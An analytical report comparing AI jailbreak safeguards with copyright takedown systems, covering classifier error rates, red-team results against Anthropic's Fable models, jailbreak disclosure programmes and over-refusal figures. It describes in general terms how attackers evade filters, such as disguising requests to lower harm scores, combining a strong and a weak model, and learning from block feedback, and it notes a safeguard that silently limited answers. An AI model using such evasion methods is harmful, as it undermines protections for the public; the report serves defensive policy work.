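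A classifier can work exactly as well as before and still not be good enough for the next model, so Amodei's explanation doesn't imply that old jailbreaks had returned. If the classifier misses one attack in a hundred, the attacker who gets through can use all of the model's capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm. A developer that carries a filter over therefore has to check both that it still works and that its old miss rate is still acceptable.

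Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on choices like this one, including which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to make these choices well. He hopes competitors will copy responsible practices once one company shows they are possible.

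Competition could also shorten the pause. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic will not stand by while rivals overtake it. If the company came under pressure to release, outsiders would struggle to judge whether the classifiers had improved enough, unless Anthropic had committed to a measurable standard beforehand. That standard could include a maximum success rate for new attacks and no confirmed regressions on severe old ones.

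A pause also keeps customers on the current models for longer. Anthropic still has to fix any jailbreaks people find in those models, and each fix adds another attack to the test suite that the delayed model must pass.

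## How many legitimate requests the fixes block

A fix that stays in place also keeps blocking some legitimate requests. The share of its blocks that are mistakes depends on how accurate the filter is and how rare attacks are.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Since the rest number almost 10 million, that is about 10,000 legitimate requests. The filter blocks about 10,100 requests in all, and only about 1% of those blocks are right. Here is what happens when the rates change:

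| Harmful requests in 10 million | Share of them caught | Share of legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 50% |

About half of a good filter's blocks are right when its false positive rate is about equal to the share of requests that are harmful. In the last row, one request in 1,000 is an attack, perhaps because a jailbreak has spread on a forum, and the same filter's blocks are right half the time. The example's 0.1% false positive rate is somewhat pessimistic, since Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused only about 0.05% of real traffic. But with 100 harmful requests in 10 million, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.05% would still block about 5,000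 legitimate requests, and only about 2% of its blocks would be right.

A filter may be worth having even if 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are legitimate, if the remaining one could help somebody make a biological weapon. But a single block is very weak evidence against a user. If the service suspended accounts after one block, it could suspend about 100 innocent people for every attacker. Waiting for several blocks helps less than expected, because false positives often come from the same people, such as a security engineer who may trigger the same filter every day.

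The risk of a wrongful block also grows over a session. If a programmer sends 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 5%.

### Many small fixes

Suppose a developer adds 50 narrow fixes in a year, and each wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 5,000 (0.02%). If no two fixes block the same requests, together they block 1%, or 100,000 of the 10 million. If they all block the same ones, the total stays at 0.02%. The actual total is probably somewhere in between, but a developer who looks at each fix separately would approve all 50 without learning what it is.

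A limit on the total would prevent this. To keep 50 non-overlapping fixes under 0.1% in total, each can block at most 0.002% of legitimate requests. Showing that one fix meets this limit takes about 150,000 legitimate requests with no wrongful blocks, by the rule that the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of clean trials. The developer should also test harmless requests that resemble the attack, because some of PatchBench's repairs blocked many of these and a random sample may contain hardly any.

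Developers can also remove old fixes. They can first switch one off in a test system, rerun the stored attacks and their variants, and see whether newer layers stop them all. If the newer layers do, the old fix may be adding false positives but very little protection.

### Mistaken copyright notices

Researchers know more about mistakes in copyright removal requests, because copyright holders have sent them to American platforms under the same law since 1998. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them about Google's web search. Law students checked the sampled requests by hand, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

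"Questionable" covers several kinds of problem. In about 4% of requests, the material didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect, which suggests about 4.5 million clear mistakes in the full set. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying, such as for criticism. The 30% is therefore the share of requests that were doubtful, since many in these last two groups could have turned out to be valid.

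Requests about Google's image search were much worse, with 70% in serious doubt. However, one person sent 53% of these requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share in serious doubt falls to a little over a third.

Karaganis told TorrentFreak, for *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that human senders were even worse on average than automated ones. He thought the problem with automation was its scale, which leaves nobody time to look at the material. Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time, so it presumably honoured most of the questionable ones.

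Commentators on the rightsholders' side objected to how the press used the 30% figure. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* points out that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google, so it can't support a claim about all takedown requests. A University of Akron blog called the data incomplete and the policy recommendations dubious. Google did help pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed this and said that no funder directed the work or saw the results early. The objection about the sample is fair, since most of the platforms Urban and colleagues interviewed received relatively few notices and still had people review them, but the mismatched requests were mistaken either way.

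The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) keeps a list of studies on wrongful removal. It acknowledges that many of these studies come from academics or advocates who want to protect lawful speech, and that there is much less data on illegal material that platforms fail to remove.

Some mistakes are also very hard to notice. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* (2025) reports that about 35% of that year's removal requests to Google Search, more than 1.7 billion links, were for pages that weren't in its index. Google blacklists these pages in advance, so the owner of a wrongly reported page may never learn why it doesn't appear in search results.

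### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that rightsholders supply. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the rightsholder, who has chosen in advance whether to block the video, take its advertising revenue or just track it. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rightsholders chose to take the revenue in over 90% of cases.

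*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), reports about 2.5 billion copyright claims on YouTube in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, and 67% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

People read such figures in opposite ways. In *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube discussed its report on early 2021 and stressed that uploaders disputed few claims, especially automated ones. Rightsholders can take this to mean that nearly all claims are sound. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* concluded from the same report that "over-blocking is real". There were hundreds of millions of claims, so even a tiny share of disputes involved many people, and uploaders usually won those disputes.

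Neither the number of disputes nor the number that uploaders win measures how often Content ID is wrong. An uploader may accept a mistaken claim because the video stays up and the lost revenue is small. Pursuing a dispute is also risky. If the rightsholder rejects the dispute and then the appeal, it must file a formal removal request, which can take down the video and put a strike on the uploader's channel. The digital rights group EFF adds that unhappy users can't protest by leaving, because YouTube has no real competitor.

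Successful disputes are ambiguous too, because most succeed when the rightsholder releases the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study of 29 claims in which rightsholders approved eight disputes and let the other 21 expire. Some of those claims may have been valid but not worth an employee's time.

Uploaders won disputes over about 0.34% of all claims. If every win corrected a real mistake and every wronged uploader disputed, the error rate would be 0.34%. The published figures are also consistent with an error rate of 17%, which would follow if only one in 50 wronged uploaders disputed.

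Arnórsson and colleagues avoided this problem by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone. It usually recognised the music correctly, but the ownership information was often incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube doesn't require rightsholders to enter the date when a copyright expires, so claims can continue after that date. The test uploads weren't a random sample of YouTube videos, so the result doesn't mean that half of all claims are wrong.

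The audit also supports a complaint from smaller rightsholders. Content ID flagged about 90% of works from major labels but only about half of those from other labels. It therefore blocks both too much and too little. No change of threshold would fix both problems, but better ownership records might.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted a high false positive rate when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the announcement, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

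The average included users with very different experiences. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block.

Scientists had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science exam questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted blocked questions as failures. The safeguards probably blocked well over a third of the questions.

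This was partly deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Harmless and dangerous biology can also look alike. For instance, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

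A safety margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a plainly harmful request scores 90. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score to 70. If the threshold is 60, the filter still blocks it. If the developer raises the threshold to 80 to please customers, the disguised request gets through. The filter would block the undisguised request at either threshold, so a test that used only plain harmful requests would show no loss of security.

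### What the later filters let through

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study biology, but it still passed queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

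An 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new filter misses more harmful requests. In the opening example, a cut that size would remove about 8,600 of the 10,100 blocks, which could include all 99 correct blocks or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. Anthropic didn't give a miss rate for the filter before or after the change.

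Misses are much harder to measure than false positives. If reviewers read 1,000 blocked requests in the example, they would find about 990 legitimate ones and could estimate fairly accurately how many legitimate requests the filter blocks. They would have to search nearly 10 million allowed requests to find the one harmful request that got through. Developers therefore have to test filters on harmful requests they have written or collected, and the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of that collection.

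Anthropic published more of this evidence with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules, as ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* notes. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, which attackers often have to search because they lack the source code. A developer can cut false positives this way without making its classifier better at telling legitimate requests from harmful ones.

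Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers got a perfect score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests. That is reassuring, but a perfect score can't reveal a small decline on harder cases. A second, more demanding test gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model. The attacker learns which calls were blocked and can go back to try another approach. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

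Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions the testers produced a working exploit, but only by combining permitted answers from Fable 5.1 with help from a weaker model. Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes on the 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

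There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic reduced false positives in cybersecurity without a large loss of protection. For the August biology filter, the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's own statements.

The model's own refusals changed as well. Anthropic tested them without the classifiers, on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages:

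| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, bare model | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, with Claude.ai's instructions | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests refused, bare model | 0.01% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, with Claude.ai's instructions | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused about 40% fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and gave practically no more unsafe answers. The bare model gave about three-quarters more unsafe answers, and its refusals of harmless requests barely fell because Fable 5 had hardly refused any. Most of the decline in safety relative to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic says it grades these answers strictly and that many of them discouraged drug use.

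The table also shows that adding the instructions to Fable 5.1 cut unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47% but raised wrongful refusals from zero to 0.34%. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, but a company that builds on the model without them has to write its own instructions to get it.

### Softer responses than a refusal

A developer that can't make its filter much more precise can pass flagged requests to a weaker model, which makes each false positive less disruptive for most users. In the independent tests of Fable 5, the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on a difficult benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the diverted users evidently got useful help.

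Like the fix for Amazon's finding, this guards only the abilities that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. Trajectory Labs' four exploits also show that an attacker may get more from using two models together than from either one alone.

Developers must also decide whether to tell users when a safeguard limits a response. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with building frontier language models without notifying users. After complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. When a restriction is hidden, honest users may assume a poor answer is the model's best and never report that they were restricted by mistake. Making it visible does give attackers the same feedback that Anthropic's automated attacker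 receives, but the developer can limit that advantage by watching for accounts that trigger many blocks. Telling users therefore seems the better choice in most cases.

Appeals work better for disputed videos than for blocked requests. YouTube holds a video's advertising revenue during a dispute and then pays the winner, so an uploader who was right mainly faces a delay. A programmer whose request is blocked can't use an answer that arrives 30 days later. Urban and colleagues also found that people rarely used the formal procedure for contesting takedowns, and that platforms generally considered it impractical.

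An AI developer can still use complaints to find wrongly blocked requests and add them to the harmless examples in the next round of training. It shouldn't treat the number of complaints as an error rate, for the same reasons that apply to YouTube's disputes. Anthropic used a better measure for Fable 5.1. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many the new filter would block. This count includes people who would never have complained, although it depends on the language model's judgement. By this measure, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

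Professionals who need the blocked capability itself can apply for vetted access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. If harmful requests are much rarer among approved scientists than among the public, the developer can use a looser filter for those scientists and keep the strict one for everyone else.

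Vetting can also exclude legitimate users. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, only to American companies and individuals in its programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of Mythos 5.2 must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may rule out some hospitals and law firms. The monitoring is useful because someone who steals an approved account also gets the looser filter.

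YouTube restricts Content ID for a similar reason. One bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims, as when a news channel uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against NASA's own channel. In 2024, only 7,703 rightsholders had access to Content ID. Small labels and independent artists often have to pay an intermediary to use it for them, but a student or self-employed researcher who can't pass an AI developer's vetting may have no intermediary to turn to.

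## Looking for recurrences or waiting for reports

A developer can find out that an old jailbreak works again by searching for failures itself or by waiting for somebody to report one. The online shop, for example, could rerun its two old prompts every week, or publish an email address and hope that a customer who gets the discount code will mention it.

Lawmakers have faced the same choice with online platforms. If a platform only has to act on content that someone reports, the people harmed by that content do most of the searching, at their own expense. Requiring the platform to search makes it pay for filters, and its users lose some legitimate uploads.

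### Notice and takedown in American copyright law

Congress enacted section 512 of the US copyright statute in 1998 to get copyright owners and internet services to cooperate against infringement, according to the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study*. Authors Alliance (2020), a group that represents authors, describes the procedure. A copyright owner sends the service a short notice, without having to sue. To keep its protection from liability, the service must remove the material and notify the user who posted it. If the user sends a counter-notice, the service restores the material unless the owner sues within about two weeks.

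The weakness of relying on notices is that they deal only with copies somebody has already found. Suppose a different user uploads the same pirated film each day. If the owner takes three days to find each copy and the platform takes another day to remove it, each copy is online for four days. About four copies are therefore available at any time, even though every notice works. If the platform blocked 90% of the uploads by matching and left the rest to notices, the average would fall to 0.4 copies.

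In a 2020 report on section 512, the US Copyright Office considered whether to replace this system with a stay-down duty. The Authors Guild proposed that a service that knows of an infringement should lose its protection unless it takes reasonable measures against further copies of the same work. Small creators had the most to gain, because few can afford to search the internet every day. One supporter wrote that copyright owners would still have to monitor many services and complain to each, a burden that would be "heavy but finite" instead of endless.

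Opponents replied that a service often can't tell whether a copy is unlawful. Google argued that only the rightsholder knows whether a later uploader has a licence. A music industry representative described a service that had several links to the same recording but would remove only the one listed in the notice, because the others might be authorised. Critics also doubted that filters could recognise fair use. Some rightsholders offered to limit the duty to identical or full-length copies, but the services rejected this because even a complete copy can sometimes be lawful.

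The Copyright Office thought that Congress probably never intended to require a separate notice for every link. But it advised against a general stay-down duty without significant further study, and suggested waiting to see how the new European rules worked. Haynes Boone's *Copyright Office Finds Aspects of the DMCA Unbalanced*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the report relied mostly on anecdotes. The Office acknowledged this, and said the private nature of the system made it hard to measure how common the problems were. The lack of better data is a good reason to be cautious about a new duty, but it also leaves little basis for believing that the old system works.

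### Article 17 in Europe

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringing uploads. SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17* explains that platforms can avoid this liability if they monitor uploads for works that rightsholders want kept off the service, act on notices, and make "best efforts" to stop the same works from returning.

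Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul these rules, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. The court dismissed the challenge in *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that platforms had to review content before publication, but found that the directive included the necessary safeguards.

Those safeguards limit what a platform has to search for. Rightsholders must first supply the relevant information about their works. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression, and users must be able to complain about a block. A platform also doesn't have to block an upload in advance if doing so would require an independent legal assessment, which is close to the limit the Court had set in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. The Court recognised that in some cases only a notice from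 the rightsholder can lead to removal.

Article 17 therefore combines both methods. A platform can search for a full copy of a film, but a parody that uses two minutes of it may need a notice and a human decision. The Court didn't say how accurate a filter has to be, so a platform has to choose a threshold without knowing whether a judge would accept it.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

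The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate pictures and videos, including realistic AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. The victim must first find a copy and send the platform a valid request. The platform then has 48 hours to remove that copy and must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies".

The Act doesn't expressly require platforms to block later uploads. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, tells platforms in its guidance to businesses that victims don't have to report duplicates. But to keep the image from reappearing, it only asks platforms to "consider" hashing and sharing their hashes with other companies. A victim whose picture comes back a month later may therefore have to send another request.

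The type of hash a platform needs also depends on whether "identical" means the same file, which an exact hash can find, or a picture that looks the same, which requires a perceptual hash. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), published by the law firm Orrick after enforcement began, lists the duty to find copies among the points that remain uncertain.

The Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove anything doubtful. A violation can cost $53,088, while a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable. If the FTC punished every violation, leaving up an image with only a 1% chance of being unlawful would carry an expected penalty of about $530. The Act also contains no counter-notice procedure like the one in section 512. Many people would accept some wrongful removals to get private sexual images taken down quickly, but the same rules would be much harder to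 defend for political speech.

Enforcement of the Take It Down Act began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It also warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). The agency said it was investigating violations (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026), and it was still inviting complaints in September (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

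Some enforcement concerns offenders rather than the platforms' duty to remove content. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for a man whose crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence.

A duty that covers only identical copies has limited effect on the nudify sites, because a user whose fake picture is removed can generate another in seconds, and the new one won't match the old. A platform that wants to stop such pictures from returning has to control the tool that makes them, as X tried to do with Grok's image editing.

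### What searching costs

Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on YouTube's Content ID. US law didn't require the system. Haynes Boone notes that the largest services had built fingerprinting systems that went beyond their legal duties. YouTube had a commercial reason to build Content ID, because most matching videos stay up and earn advertising revenue.

Smaller companies can license a filter from a supplier such as Audible Magic, whose audio matching Facebook has used, but the fee may be a serious expense for them. If a filter cost $100,000 a year, a platform with 10,000 users would pay $10 per user, while one with 100 million users would pay a tenth of a cent. Staff to handle disputes would add to both figures.

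Some services can't buy a suitable filter at any price. A representative of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the Copyright Office that no existing product could handle all its text, images, audio and video. The Office also worried that some filters might have only one supplier, which could charge whatever it liked. It had not investigated prices or terms in detail and recommended that someone do so before filters become compulsory.

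Article 17 reduces the burden on young companies with a small turnover. They mainly have to seek licences and act on notices, although those with more than five million visitors a month must also try to prevent repeat uploads. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, objected that such limits encourage companies to stay small. Companies near a limit may do so, but without an exemption some companies might never start.

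A duty to search is easiest to justify when the item is specific, somebody has already established that it is harmful, and a machine can recognise it with little judgement. Victims then don't have to report the same item repeatedly, and the work required of the platform is fairly predictable. The duty is harder to justify for items that must be judged in context, because the platform has to make many legal decisions quickly and risks more by leaving something up than by taking it down.

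German courts have also considered how a service behaves. They imposed a heavier duty to search on the file-hosting company RapidShare than on ordinary hosting services because it had rewarded users whose files attracted many downloads, which the judges regarded as encouraging piracy. This approach places the heavier duty on companies that profit from the problem, but someone first has to prove that they do.

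### Searching for jailbreaks

AI developers can look for recurring jailbreaks in several ways, and the cheapest is to rerun only the attacks they already know about. Running 500 stored attacks 20 times each on a new model would take 10,000 exchanges, which would cost $100 at one cent each. Even if long agentic tasks made the test a hundred times more expensive, a large developer could easily afford the $10,000.

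Discovering new attacks costs far more. OpenAI's search for GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 GPU hours, counted as hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. A thousand A100s would need about a month to do that much work. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the search would have cost more than $1.4 million.

OpenAI used several automated methods to search for jailbreaks. Some programs repeatedly adjusted a prompt to make it more effective, others learned from rewards for successful attacks, and others used extra computation to try and refine ideas. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on tasks that could involve hundreds of tool calls, because an attacker has to get past the safeguards at every step. It promised to keep the automated search running after release.

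| Method | Who does the work | When it can find a recurrence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning stored attacks | The developer, at low cost | Before release, or at the next scheduled run | Attacks and variants that nobody stored |
| Automated search for new attacks | The developer, at high cost | Before release, if the search reaches it | Techniques that the search programs don't try |
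| Monitoring real conversations | The developer, with some loss of privacy for users | During or after an attack | Attacks that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Waiting for reports | Outside researchers and users | After somebody finds it and decides to report it | Attacks whose finders keep quiet |

OpenAI's experience shows why a developer needs more than one of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute kept breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards despite OpenAI's very large search for jailbreaks, and OpenAI's searches of GPT-6 Astra found jailbreaks that four outside teams had missed.

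The overlap between two methods can give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks both have missed. Suppose a developer's search finds 60 jailbreaks and outside researchers report 40, with 24 appearing in both sets. The search found 24 of the 40 reported jailbreaks, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all jailbreaks, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together found 76, so both missed about 24.

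Biologists use this method to count fish, but it is less reliable for jailbreaks because people share them on forums. If both groups find the same easy jailbreaks, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The developer would also need a consistent definition of "the same jailbreak". Even so, a small overlap would be a useful warning that many more jailbreaks haven't been found.

### Why few people report a jailbreak

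Notices work fairly well for copyright because the owner of a song wants unauthorized copies removed and can search for them. A jailbreak usually happens in a private conversation, and the person who sees it succeed may be the attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. Such users won't report the jailbreaks they find, so developers depend heavily on researchers who look for jailbreaks without wanting to use them.

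Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers make reporting needlessly difficult. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they had.

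An address for reports isn't enough either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing more has little reason to report the next jailbreak.

The NDAs can also hide recurrences. Anthropic's bounty terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without permission. If an old jailbreak worked again on a later model, the researcher who found it could tell Anthropic but might not be allowed to tell anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

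Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working prompt before the fix would help attackers. Traditionally, someone who finds a computer security flaw keeps it secret for a few months while the vendor repairs it, and may then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes.

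Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 comes closer to this. It runs on HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports, and anyone can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing, so it relies on researchers' goodwill and their wish for public credit.

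Anthropic also announced a team to watch its most important reporting channels day and night. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The promise sets no deadline for a complete fix.

The cybersecurity channel is much more open than the biological one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure is the reason, because Anthropic set up the cybersecurity channel after the government's order against Fable 5. That pressure probably explains the timing, but there is also a reason to treat the subjects differently, because a software company can patch a flaw after it is published, while nobody can withdraw published instructions for a biological weapon.

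### Google's objection

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button. A separate form for legal complaints included a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them explain a jailbreak method, as opposed to a particular bad answer.

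They also reject Google's view of how long a fix takes, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Rapid Response experiments support this claim for variants of a known attack, but less so when the strategy changed. Google still seems to be right about the larger problem, because the institute repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6, and fixing each reported jailbreak didn't remove the underlying weakness.

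But Google's argument is about fixing jailbreaks, and a developer can receive a report long before it knows how to fix the cause. Slow repairs are a reason to want reports earlier, because the developer could meanwhile block the reported method, watch for accounts that use it, or limit access to the most dangerous abilities. It could also rerun the reported attack on the next model.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from asking for reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers might help plaintiffs prove negligence. Section 512 of US copyright law creates nearly the opposite incentive, because it protects platforms from liability if they handle copyright notices properly. Lawmakers could offer AI developers limited protection if they investigate reports promptly, but not if they read them and do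 nothing.

### A clearing house and published repair times

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, independent of government and developers, that would take reports all year and judge their severity by a common standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give developers a limited time to fix the problem, and then help the researcher publish. Developers would jointly fund rewards. CNAS had proposed giving a similar role to US government agencies.

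The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988, is the model for this kind of reporting. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can still decline to take part. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information, but outside researchers need a way to contribute their findings.

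Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and his contacts give him an unusually good view of how companies respond. He says that despite these contacts, companies dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to make repairs.

A clearing house would also create new risks. Its collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and it would have to screen out poisoned reports before passing the rest on to developers.

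The clearing house would also publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Publishing repair times would put useful pressure on developers, but a simple average could mislead. Suppose a developer receives ten reports, fixes six in an average of three days and never fixes the other four. Its average repair time is three days if the calculation leaves out the four unfixed jailbreaks. It would be fairer to publish the share fixed within a set period, which here would be 60% within, say, 30 days.

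A deadline could also encourage weak fixes. A developer can block the exact text of a prompt in an hour, while retraining a classifier to catch variants may take a week. Someone other than the developer should retest each fix with new variants before it counts as meeting the deadline, and test it again on the next model. The clearing house could then publish the share of fixes that still worked after six months. Users would learn more from that than from the speed of the first repair.

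### Lyrics and future models

Two copyright cases have produced legal duties that come close to stay-down for AI. In *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers complained that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. The two sides settled part of the dispute through a stipulation, an agreement that a federal judge in California approved in January 2025.

Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change how they work, but not in a way that materially reduces their effectiveness. The agreement prohibits regressions but doesn't require a particular filter, so Anthropic can replace an old filter with a better one without going back to court.

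The agreement leaves much of the searching to the publishers. If they find the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate quickly and then either explain in writing when and how it will address the problem or say clearly that it won't. The publishers can take a refusal back to the judge, which gives them more power than an ordinary bounty hunter.

The stipulation sets no maximum failure rate. The publishers would need comparable tests of the old and new systems to show that a new model had made the guardrails materially worse. Anthropic could run such tests before each release, but outsiders may lose access to the old model. Keeping the earlier prompts and results would help both sides.

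In March 2025 the judge refused to bar Anthropic from using the lyrics to train future models while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. The agreement therefore controls what Claude gives to users, but Anthropic can keep training on the lyrics during the case.

The Munich regional court went further in November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the answers and the lyrics memorised in the models were unlawful copies. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users who had typed the prompts, and ordered it to stop. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

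If higher courts accept this reasoning, an output filter won't be a complete fix, because it can stop users from seeing the lyrics but leaves the copy in the model's weights. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, train a new model without them or obtain a licence. A successor trained on the same songs could contain new copies even if it never output them.

Courts don't agree on this point. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used in training. That approach would give a developer more reason to focus on outputs.

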